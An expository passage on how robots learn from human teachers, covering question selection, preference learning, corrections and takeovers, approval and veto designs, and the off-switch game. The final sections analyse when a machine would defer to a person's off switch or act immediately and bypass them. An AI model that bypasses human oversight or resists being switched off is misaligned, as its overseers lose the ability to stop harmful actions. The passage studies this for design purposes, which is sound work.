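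1. For each rule, count how many of the teacher's examples it fits.
2. Keep the rules with the highest count. These are the committee. If the teacher has made no mistakes, they are the rules that fit every example.
3. For each possible pair, see how many rules in the committee classify it as a house.
4. Ask about a pair on which the committee divides most evenly.

The software can recover from a wrong label because it keeps count instead of discarding a rule after one mismatch. In the paper's example, eight rules remained after three labelled pairs. All eight gave the same label to some pairs, so asking about those would have taught Simon nothing. Another pair divided the rules six to two. The best questions divided them four to four, because either answer would eliminate half.

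Information theory measures the value of an answer in bits. If the eight rules are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is 3 bits, because three halvings (eight to four, to two, to one) leave a single rule. A question that splits them four to four yields 1 bit. With a seven-one split, there is a 7 in 8 chance that the answer eliminates only the odd rule out, which is worth log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. There is a 1 in 8 chance that it leaves only that rule, which is worth the full 3 bits. On average the question yields

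7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 3 = 0.54 bits.

Now suppose that the teacher gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random. The robot still can't predict the answer to the four-four question, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. But some of that uncertainty comes from the teacher's mistakes and has nothing to do with the rule. That part is

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits,

which leaves 0.53 bits of information about the rule. An error rate of 10 per cent therefore costs the robot almost half of what it could have learned, and the best question is now worth slightly less than the seven-one question was with a perfect teacher. The seven-one question itself drops to 0.25 bits. To collect 3 bits, the robot needs at least six answers instead of three.

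Simon could not always ask its best question because it could request a change to only one of the two pieces at a time. Reaching the most useful pair sometimes took two requests, and the pair in between might give it no new information. When 24 people taught Simon without questions, only six succeeded in teaching it the exact rule. Results were significantly better in the sessions with questions, but the session without questions always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

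### Choosing between two motions

A pair of shapes either is a house or isn't, but a person may also care how fast an arm moves or how near it passes to a laptop. Researchers often represent such wishes with a *reward function*, a formula that gives each motion a score:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The robot can measure the features. It has to learn the weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, which express how much the teacher cares about each feature.

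In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learn the weights from preference queries. People may be unable to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or steer an arm with many joints, and they find it hard to put a number on a motion. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh contrasts rating a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 with saying which of two manoeuvres is safer. A demonstration can also differ from what the person wants. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan cite earlier work in which people thought they wanted a car that drove as they did, but actually wanted a more defensive one.

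The robot learns something about the weights from each choice. Suppose motion A passes 20 centimetres further from the laptop than motion B but carries the cup 10 centimetres higher above the table, and the teacher wants the cup kept low. If the teacher prefers A, a centimetre of clearance must matter more than half as much as a centimetre of height. The software lowers the probability of weights that break this condition but doesn't rule them out, because people make mistakes. A common model sets the chance of choosing A at 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 88 per cent when A is ahead by 2.

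Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair of motions expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. This is close to Simon's method, but with a continuous range of weights instead of a list of rules. Their software also creates the motions rather than picking them from a ready-made set. In simulated driving, it learned the reward function faster than versions without either one of these features.

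### Questions people can answer

Choosing questions to remove the most volume can produce ones that people can't answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. To cut the range in half, it shows a person one motion at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1. A perfect observer's answer would be very useful, but a real person can't see the difference.

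Bıyık and colleagues also proved that the volume measure gives its highest score to a question with two identical motions. The measure scores a question higher when its answer is harder to predict. With identical motions, each answer has a probability of one half whatever the weights are, so the formula counts half the volume as removed. But the answer removes the same share from every set of weights, so the robot learns nothing about which is right. They suggest that the method had worked in practice because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a different, more useful question.

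Their alternative is to maximise the expected information:

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − teacher's uncertainty about the answer.

The same subtraction reduced Simon's best question from 1 bit to 0.53. For 4.9 against 5.1 metres per second, both terms are close to 1 bit, so the answer would tell the robot almost nothing. If the robot compares 2 with 8, the dividing line is still 5, but only a person whose preferred speed is near 5 will hesitate. The method doesn't need a separate bonus for easy questions, because a question that the teacher can't answer reliably already scores badly.

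Fifteen participants used two simulations and 12 used a physical robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They found the information-based questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, the researchers also compared the behaviour learned by each method, and participants preferred the behaviour learned from the information-based questions.

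The robot can also use the calculation to decide when to stop asking. The designer assigns a penalty to each question, and the robot stops when no question is worth more than its penalty. But this depends on the model of how reliably people choose. If the model overestimates how reliably a tired teacher chooses, the robot will keep asking questions that are harder for the teacher than the model predicts.

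Basu and colleagues get more information from each comparison by asking for an explanation. After choosing between two driving styles, the person names the feature that mattered most, such as speed or distance to other cars. The choice gives at most 1 bit. Naming one of the paper's seven features can add at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, but usually adds less because the robot can partly guess the answer. In simulations with up to 40 questions, the robot learned the reward function faster with these explanations than with choices alone, even when the simulated people made mistakes.

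Having to explain a choice may also improve it. Basu and colleagues estimated from a small pilot study that, for two motions whose scores differ by half a point, people would pick the better one about 69 per cent of the time when they only compared, and 94 per cent when they also named a feature. But the questions were not the same in both cases, because the software that asked for explanations tended to choose motions that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare anyway.

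### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A question also gives the teacher information about the robot, and that information can be misleading. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that puts away dishes. The arm has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a motion that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and never comes down to the stack. The two motions differ clearly in height, but a person watching may conclude that the robot still hasn't learned where the dishes go.

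Habibian and colleagues assume that people think the robot is unsure about a feature if it differs between the two motions, and that the robot understands the feature if both motions treat it alike. The robot can use this model to choose questions that reveal what it has learned. If that is its only aim, however, it asks questions with useless answers, such as a choice between two motions that both stack the dishes and have the same average height, one rising and the other descending. Habibian and colleagues therefore combine this aim with that of gaining information, using a weight set by the designer. The combined method might compare a motion that stays low throughout with one that starts high and comes down, both ending at the stack. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions increasingly serve to show what it knows.

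An online survey of 50 people supported the model of the teacher. Participants could tell from the questions alone which preferences the robot was unsure about. In a study with a physical arm, ten people rated the combined method's questions as easier and more revealing than purely informative ones, but saw no significant difference in how well the robot learned.

A further study with ten people tested whether this helped them decide when to stop teaching. They could stop and put the robot to work at any point, up to 12 questions. The robot had usually learned the dish task after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, nobody was confident enough to stop, so everyone answered all 12. With the combined method, they typically stopped after about six. In a separate task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, and people noticed the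 gap only with the combined method. This matters because questions that gave people false confidence in the robot would do more harm than confusing ones.

### Asking about the part it misunderstood

A robot can also tell the teacher in words what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just busy with the cup.

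The method first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares these figures with simulated demonstrations in which the teacher did or did not attend to that feature, then calculates which set of features the real teacher most probably neglected. With four features there are 16 possible sets, and a language model can remove irrelevant features beforehand. The robot names the neglected feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it updates its reward function, it relies on the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and on the old ones for the rest.

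In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations and asked for up to five more. It generally recovered the right reward function faster with targeted requests than with requests about randomly chosen features. The researchers then used a physical robot arm to test three ways of asking on 12 people. The robot either simply asked for another demonstration, first showed the motion it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Every participant used all three, giving three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance to a person and distance to a laptop.

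The results give the change in true reward as a fraction of its range across all the test motions. True reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and fell by 0.018 after a bare request and by 0.016 after the robot showed its motion. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain was only about 2 per cent of the range.

Most of the improvement seems to come from how the robot used the new demonstrations. When the researchers treated old and new demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even though the robot had named the feature. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. People who heard the feature named paid less attention to the other features, so their demonstrations were probably misleading unless the robot knew which feature they were about. A robot that has just asked about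 the laptop has good reason to assume that the next demonstration is about it.

The study did not test the robot's diagnosis on people, because the researchers made sure it always named the right feature. Naming even the right feature left room for misunderstanding. When people were told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some moved the cup well away, while others showed a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. The explanation did not significantly reduce people's scores on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's motion, and two preferred the request alone.

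### Possibilities the robot does not represent

All these calculations compare only possibilities the software already contains. Simon could learn the exact rule for "house" because the researchers chose one its software could express. If the teacher had meant "the two pieces are the same colour", no rule on Simon's list would have been right, since each rule can only require particular colours. The software would still have kept the rules that fitted the most examples. Once those rules agreed about every pair, the calculation would have given every further question a value of 0 bits, even though Simon's answer was wrong.

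Reward functions have the same limit. Merker and colleagues assume that someone has given the robot a list that includes every relevant feature. If the teacher wants the arm to move quietly and noise is not on the list, the robot can't identify noise as the neglected feature. It may instead explain the teacher's choices by something that accompanies noise, such as speed, and learn to move slowly even where speed would be harmless. The stopping rule doesn't prevent this, because it also counts only information about the listed features.

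Designers can leave room for an unexpected answer. KnowNo's extra option, "an option not listed here", lets the teacher reject the whole list, though that alone doesn't tell the robot what is missing. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes". Even then, the teacher has no reason to mention the full box of cereal unless the robot asks about roughly the right thing.

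## The case for acting first: robots that learn from human corrections

A teacher who watches the robot work can correct it without waiting for it to ask the right question. If the robot tips a half-empty cereal box as though it were full, the teacher can see that no cereal is coming out and tilt the box further, even though the robot's software doesn't represent how full a box is.

Chernova and Veloso argued in 2009 that recognising a mistake takes knowledge of the task, which a learning robot still lacks. The teacher often has more information, too. The robot car that Kelly and colleagues trained received only seven numbers, such as its speed and its distance to the next obstacle in each lane. The driver could see the whole road, and so might notice an error that looked normal in those numbers.

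Corrections also provide training data from the situations where the policy actually fails, which someone recording demonstrations in advance would have to guess. In *DeMaVLA*, operators of folding robots step in when a grasp slips or the cloth ends up crooked. Small errors like these add up over a long fold and produce states that nobody would think to demonstrate. Like DAgger's labels, the corrections show the policy what to do in the states it reaches, but operators don't have to label every step.

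A human-gated system also does not need the ensembles, risk scores and calibrated cut-offs that robot-gated systems use to detect their own failures. It still works when the policy gives a wrong action high confidence, provided that someone is watching.

### Supplying the action afterwards

Chernova and Veloso's method, Corrective Demonstration, suits a robot that picks from a short list of actions. Their simulated car could only stay in its lane or move one lane to the left or right.

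1. When the car starts an action on its own, the software stores the state in which it made the choice.
2. While the action is under way, the software checks at every time step whether the teacher has entered a different one.
3. If so, it pairs the teacher's action with the stored state and adds the pair to the training data.
4. It retrains the classifier and recalculates the thresholds for asking.

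Suppose the car drives up too close behind a slower one. By the time the teacher reacts, the car should already have been changing lanes. If the software attached "move left" to the present moment, as it does with answers to queries, the car might learn to swerve at the last second. The correction also gives the car more information than a reprimand, which would rule out one of the three possible actions without identifying the right one.

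A correction adds to the training data but doesn't interrupt the current action, so the car may still hit the one in front. The correction also applies only to the state in which that action began, so a teacher who reacts one action too late labels the wrong state. Chernova and Veloso slowed the simulator from five frames a second to two to help the teacher correct accurately, but a real road can't be slowed down. In the slowed simulator, a car taught by corrections alone learned to drive its test without collisions.

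### Taking the controls

With a physical robot, the teacher usually wants to fix the problem as well as record it. In HG-DAgger, the driver steers back to a safe part of the road. The software then adds those actions to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.

Kelly and colleagues wanted the driver to have uninterrupted control because they expected it to produce better training data. They compared this with the coin-toss variant of DAgger, in which the driver and the policy share control. The driver's share began at 85 per cent and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round. By the fifth round it was 44 per cent (0.85⁵), so more than half of the driver's commands had no effect. This can feel to the driver like a delay in the steering. People tend to respond by steering harder, and the software then records their overcorrections as good driving. Pilots can make an aircraft oscillate in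 a similar way.

Each method started with a policy trained to imitate 10,000 of the driver's actions and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's rates of collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily than DAgger's. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay was the cause, but they did not test that explanation separately.

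They also ran the comparison on a real car with virtual obstacles. In the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the policy trained only by copying had one collision and six departures. They acknowledge that these counts are too small to support firm conclusions.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's uncertainty. Their policy was an ensemble, and the software logged how much its members' outputs differed whenever the driver took over. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these values, which came from the rounds in which the policy was closest to its final form. In simulation, the final policy collided about 12 times as often per metre, and left the road about 20 times as often, when it started from states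 above this threshold as when it started from states below it.

A robot could use such a threshold to decide when to call for help, instead of the percentiles in ThriftyDAgger. But a threshold based on an average would still miss confident errors, where the human took over even though the ensemble barely disagreed.

### Pushing the arm

When a robot arm is carrying a cup across a table, pushing the arm is often the easiest way to correct it. Arms designed for contact with people commonly act like a spring, giving way when pushed and returning to the planned path when the person lets go. If the arm is carrying the cup too high, the person has to hold the arm down until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot treat the push as evidence about what the person wants, since the person would have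 had no reason to push the arm if it had been moving as they wished.

Their method uses the same weighted sum of features as preference queries, but the robot learns the weights while doing the task.

1. The software plans the path with the highest score under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes, it estimates the path they have in mind by bending the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. A harder push bends it further.
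3. It adds up each feature along both paths and changes the weights:

   new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path),

   where α sets how much a single push counts.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and repeats the process for as long as the person keeps pushing.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that people push, with some error, towards paths that score well under the true weights, and that people prefer to push as little as possible. The rule gives approximately the most probable weights under those assumptions. The person's effort drops out of the calculation because it doesn't depend on the weights.

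For a worked example, take two features, the cup's height above the table and its distance from a laptop, each added up over ten points along the path. Both weights start at 0, so the robot is indifferent to both. The planned path keeps the cup 0.4 metres high and 0.1 metres from the laptop, for totals of 4 and 1. The person pushes the arm down and to the side. The bent path averages 0.3 metres high and 0.25 metres from the laptop, for totals of 3 and 2.5. With α = 0.2,

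height weight = 0 + 0.2 × (3 − 4) = −0.2

laptop weight = 0 + 0.2 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.3.

Under the new weights, the planned path scores −0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = −0.5, and the bent path scores −0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.15. Because the bent path now scores higher, the robot will keep the cup lower and further from the laptop even after the person lets go.

But the person may have cared only about the laptop and pressed the arm down by accident while pushing it sideways. The rule changes the height weight anyway. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with many features would have to work out which one the person meant, and would probably need more information to do so. The robot could get that information by asking a question.

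A push may also concern something the robot doesn't represent at all, such as noise. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes an approach to this problem by Bobu and colleagues, in which the robot gives less weight to corrections that its current model explains badly.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the learning arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. They pushed the learning arm for less time and with less total force than they did a spring-like arm that didn't learn, and the learning arm followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm. However, the researchers had chosen the goal and shown it to the participants beforehand. They also gave the robot only two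 features, speed and the one that mattered for the task, so it had little opportunity to misinterpret a push.

Participants did not find the learning arm any more predictable. One said that after a hard push the arm sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". Updating straight after each correction should at least make the robot easier to follow than updating in batches. Habibian and colleagues point out that a person who sees the behaviour change at once can tell how the robot interpreted the correction, whereas after a batch update they may not know which correction made the difference.

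### What the moment of a correction reveals

A robot can also learn from when the teacher steps in. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) builds on the observation that, in manipulation tasks, people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as getting a ring onto a peg, and to hand back control once it is through. A takeover therefore shows both which part of the task is difficult and how to do it, and the method gives samples from takeovers extra weight in training.

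HG-DAgger adds training data only from the periods when the teacher takes over, so a ten-minute drive with one minute of takeovers adds one minute of data. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue that the other nine minutes also contain feedback. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, treats undisturbed driving as tacit approval, because the teacher could have stepped in and chose not to. It treats the robot's driving just before a takeover as bad, and learns from the teacher's driving what to do instead.

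The software turns these judgements into constraints on a value function, a learned estimate of how good an action is in a given state. Driving that the teacher left alone has to score on the acceptable side of a limit, and driving that led to a takeover has to score on the other side. Leaving the robot alone is a weaker signal than a label, because it means only that the action was good enough, and the teacher might have done something different. But it still helps the robot learn more from a short period of teaching. In tests with a human expert on a real and a simulated driving task, the method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control, or a few hundred samples.

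Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in more closely. They assume that a person compares the action they would take themselves with the one they expect from the robot. In simplified form, the formula that Bıyık gives in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* is

chance of stepping in = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − cost of stepping in).

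Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the sum in brackets into a probability. The cost covers both physical and mental effort. Suppose the person's own action is worth 5 and the cost is 1. If they expect the robot to do something worth 2, the sum is 2 and they step in 98 per cent of the time. If they expect something worth 4.5, the sum is −0.5 and they step in 31 per cent of the time. Leaving the robot alone is mild evidence that its action was close enough to theirs. Because the person acts on what they expect, the model also covers someone who stops a robot before anything has gone wrong.

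Wang and colleagues tested how much timing adds when real people make the corrections. They used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm that placed coloured blocks in matching holes. The recordings included 3,585 corrections in 7,435 trials. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. The participants thought it was learning from them, but it was following fixed plans.

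The researchers trained one model to predict when people would step in, given the arm's motion and its goal. They could then use the timing of a correction to infer the goal, since a goal was more probable if people were likely to step in at that moment under it than under the alternatives. A second model estimated the goal from where the person grasped the gripper and the direction in which they first moved it. Combining the two models gave a more accurate estimate than either alone, as long as the data excluded corrections from the last tenth of the movement. With those corrections included, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position alone. Timing also gave no benefit once the person had let go of the gripper, because people usually released it very close to the hole. Timing is therefore mainly useful for estimating the person's goal while the correction is still under way.

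Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same recordings, all within the first 90 per cent of the planned movement. The method turns each correction into two sets of comparisons. The first compares the person's motion with the planned motion it replaced, and treats the person's as better at each of 30 matching points. The second treats each moment before the takeover as worse than the previous one, on the assumption that the person's opinion of the robot fell steadily until they acted.

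The comparisons from after the takeover were particularly good for working out the goal. The comparisons from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 seconds for point-by-point comparisons from afterwards. A model that used both kinds did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data. But the training relied on knowing the true goals, and Wang has not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

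### When silence is not approval

Wang's method and Expert Intervention Learning treat a lack of correction differently. One counts undisturbed motion as acceptable, while the other assumes that the person is becoming less satisfied with it. The block-placing data give some reason to be cautious about counting it as approval. Only about a quarter of the corrections came in the first 90 per cent of the movement, so people often let the arm complete most of a faulty approach before they touched it. Some of that approach was presumably fine, and they may have been waiting to see which hole the arm would choose. Still, a robot that counted all of it as approved would have learned to start towards the wrong hole.

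The more basic objection is that the teacher may not be looking. Suppose one in five of a robot's movements is wrong, and an attentive teacher corrects nine out of ten wrong movements and never interferes with a good one. In 100 movements, the teacher leaves alone 80 good ones and 2 bad ones, so an uncorrected movement has only a 2.4 per cent chance of being wrong. If the teacher is looking only half the time, 11 bad movements go uncorrected, and the chance rises to 12 per cent. If nobody is looking, it is the original 20 per cent, so silence gives the robot no information.

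Silence is therefore useful only if the software has a reasonable estimate of how attentive the teacher is. Bıyık requires the person to be present and able to intervene. That is necessary but not enough, because someone can sit in front of the screen and think about something else, especially when the robot rarely fails. MILE's cost term can represent a person who is reluctant to step in, but a person who hasn't noticed the error isn't weighing any cost.

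*RLIF* (2023) allows for imperfect decisions in another way. Its simulated teachers step in with a certain probability when the robot's action is worse than their own by more than a set margin. The method uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. An intervention counts as a penalty, so a teacher who isn't very good at the task can still help by recognising a bad action. But the robot gets no penalty for an error the teacher misses.

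Takeovers can also mislead a robot. Wang and colleagues report that people in their earlier study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), stepped in earlier when the robot seemed more competent and sometimes corrected it unnecessarily. A robot that treats every takeover as proof of an error would learn from the unnecessary ones that acceptable actions were mistakes.

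The objection is much weaker against Corrective Demonstration and HG-DAgger, which learn only from what the teacher does. If the teacher looks away during an error, these methods miss a chance to learn, but they don't record the error as good behaviour. A sensible precaution for a method that does learn from silence would be to count it only when there is some sign that the person is paying attention, such as a recent correction or the direction of their gaze.

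### Corrections for large robot models

Developers now use corrections to train vision-language-action models. *DeMaVLA*, a model with 6.6 billion parameters, first learned from about 5,000 hours of demonstrations on two-armed robots. Its developers then used human-gated correction while the model controlled real robots folding clothes, and added the operator's actions to the training data after each round. They suggest using the rate of takeovers to judge whether the robot needs more teaching, since takeovers should become less frequent as the policy improves.

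In the final test, the robot had to take an item from a basket, spread it out and fold it within five minutes, with 20 trials for each of four kinds of item. DeMaVLA succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials, compared with 76.3 per cent for π0, an earlier model that the developers fine-tuned on folding data. The gap was biggest on towels, where DeMaVLA succeeded in every trial and π0 in 55 per cent of them.

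The comparison does not show how much of this came from corrections, because the two models also differed in their design and in the data they had learned from before the folding training, and the developers did not test DeMaVLA without the corrections. In a separate comparison, increasing the initial demonstrations from 500 hours to 5,000 raised its success at folding shirts from 55 to 100 per cent. Since demonstrations had such a large effect, the result against π0 is weak evidence for corrections in particular.

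Other developers combine corrections with reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π*0.6 model in late 2025 on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by remote operators. On some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, the training more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures also reflect all three kinds of data, not just the corrections.

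HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues presented in 2024, lets a person take over while a robot practises a task by reinforcement learning. The corrections guide the robot towards attempts that work, which it then refines through practice. Robots trained this way reached near-perfect success on tasks such as precision assembly after one to two and a half hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. Practice can make a robot faster than its teacher, which is unlikely if it only copies corrections.

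All of these systems change the model, so they need enough corrections to retrain it. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and tries to extract a reusable rule from each correction, much as Bajcsy and colleagues try to infer what a person wants from a push. The teacher takes over, fixes the problem and describes it in words, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate".

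A vision-language model then identifies the objects involved and writes a short program that defines when the rule applies and calculates a penalty for breaking it. The software checks the program against the recording. The average penalty must be higher before the takeover than during the correction, and the rule must be triggered at least once before the takeover. If the program fails either check, the vision-language model revises it. When the rule applies in a later task, the robot's main model proposes several short bursts of movement, and the software predicts where each would move the objects. The robot then carries out the one with the lowest penalty.

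In a simulated task with a mug and a coffee machine, this method reached 84 per cent success after eight corrections. A version of HG-DAgger that retrained the model reached 28 per cent with at least as many. (The paper's text gives it the same number of corrections, while a figure caption gives it three times as many.)

Bahety and colleagues also tested a single correction, about hitting the machine's steam handle, in ten new scenes. They deliberately steered the robot towards the handle, and the software detected the danger and prevented the collision every time. On a physical robot, with three to six corrections per task, the method completed an average of 61 per cent of task stages, compared with 35 per cent for the next-best method.

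The simulated results probably overstate how well the method works, because the software used the simulator's own physics to predict what each movement would do, while a physical robot has to rely on rougher predictions. The rules can describe only positions and movements, so they can't capture how hard to grip a cup. Choosing among proposed movements also doesn't help if all of them are bad. Each correction takes more work from the teacher, who has to explain it and say what type it is. In return, the robot may avoid the steam handle in kitchens it has never seen, though a person still had to notice the problem the first time and take over.

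## The case for announcing an action and waiting

A teacher usually takes the controls after seeing something start to go wrong, and by then the ring may be jammed or the coffee spilled on the laptop. If the robot shows its plan first, the teacher can reject it before anything moves. This is like Simon's label queries about pouring cereal, except that the robot asks before it acts rather than after.

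People also find it easier to judge a concrete plan than to answer an abstract question. Most people couldn't say how many centimetres a knife should stay from someone's hand, but they can see when a proposed path brings it too close. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, compare this to web search, where it is hard to name the best pages for a query but easy to click on a better result. They also showed people the plans in a simulator before the arm carried them out, because an untrained arm's first plans can be far from what anyone wants.

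### Approval, veto and editing

If a teacher is distracted, a robot that needs approval is only delayed, but a robot that announces its plan and acts unless vetoed may carry out a bad one. This happens more often when the wait is shorter. If the teacher glances at the screen every 30 seconds and the robot waits five seconds, the teacher will see about one plan in six before the robot acts on it.

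*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, sets conditions for both designs. A person who approves each action needs to see the evidence for it and the machine's uncertainty, and needs enough time to decide. A machine may act subject to a veto only within limits a person has set beforehand, and only if the action is reversible and its consequences are bounded. By that standard, a robot arm could probably lower a ring unless someone vetoed it, but it should wait for approval before carrying boiling water past someone.

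The same paper says that the person should reach a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, presumably so that they don't simply agree with it. This advice conflicts with the argument for concrete plans, because the plan is the recommendation. A robot could show the scene first and ask where the ring should go, but that is the kind of open question the plan was meant to replace.

A preview gives the robot more information if the teacher can edit it as well as approve or reject it. Suppose the arm's planned path ends to the left of the peg. If the teacher just rejects the path, the robot has to guess what was wrong, but if the teacher drags the end of the path to the right, the robot can carry out the corrected plan and learn from it. Editing takes more time and skill, though, and a teacher in a hurry may prefer to click "approve".

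### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the value of waiting mathematically. Their concern is whether a capable machine would let a person switch it off, since a machine that is off can't achieve its objective. They model a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure how much a particular action is worth to that person. The person knows, but can't write it down for the robot in advance. The robot moves first and has three choices:

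- It can act immediately and bypass the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. A person who never makes a mistake allows it in the first case and stops it in the second, so the choices are worth

acting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

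stopping = 0

waiting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting because the person prevents the loss of 20 that would otherwise occur 30 per cent of the time. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than acting, however confident the robot is. If the chance of harm were one in a thousand, waiting would still be worth 0.02 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision theory theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

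The benefit of waiting depends on the person being more likely to stop bad actions than good ones. A random power cut that stopped the robot 30 per cent of the time would stop good and bad actions equally often. Waiting to see whether the power failed would be worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is less than the 1 from acting immediately.

The robot also has to keep track of its uncertainty. If its software stored only the action's average value, 1, its calculation would include no possible harm for the person to prevent. Waiting would then be worth at most 1, and less if the person might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tests this in 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned someone's tastes from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to the person, while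 robots that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gets it wrong at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e.

If the person makes errors 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5.7, still far more than acting. At 50 per cent, when the person's decisions are no better than chance, waiting is worth 0.5, which is less than acting. The two are equal at an error rate of 6/13, or about 0.46. If the delay reduces the value of waiting by c, this limit falls to (6 − c)/13. It is about 0.31 when c is 2, and when c is more than 6, the robot should not wait even for a person who never makes mistakes.

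Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the person to be better at spotting good actions than bad ones, or the reverse. (Their main theorem has a misprint in the value of waiting, but the proof gives the right expression.) For the example, the value of waiting becomes

7 − 7 × (share of good actions refused) − 6 × (share of bad actions approved).

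If a person approves every action without looking, the robot takes the good and bad ones alike, so waiting is worth 7 − 6 = 1. Acting without asking is worth the same, and waiting also wastes the person's time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the chance that the person allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10, the person allows the good action in the example 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4, compared with about 3.5 if the person were wrong 27 per cent of the time about both actions.

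If the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve, they show that

benefit of waiting = σ²s − |μ|p.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that belief, s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the true value, and p is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting helps when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions depend strongly on how good the action is, but not when the robot is fairly sure and the person often overrules it for no good reason. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

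A designer could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, because it also needs enough information about the person's wishes to propose a good one. Benavoli and colleagues show that if every message from the person to the robot carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that a person who wants to keep a working off switch should not attach a penalty to sending the robot messages.

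A robot arm programmed always to wait doesn't do any of these calculations. The game is then more useful as a guide for the arm's designer, who has to decide which actions should require approval and whose approval is worth waiting for.

### When the person sees only part of the situation

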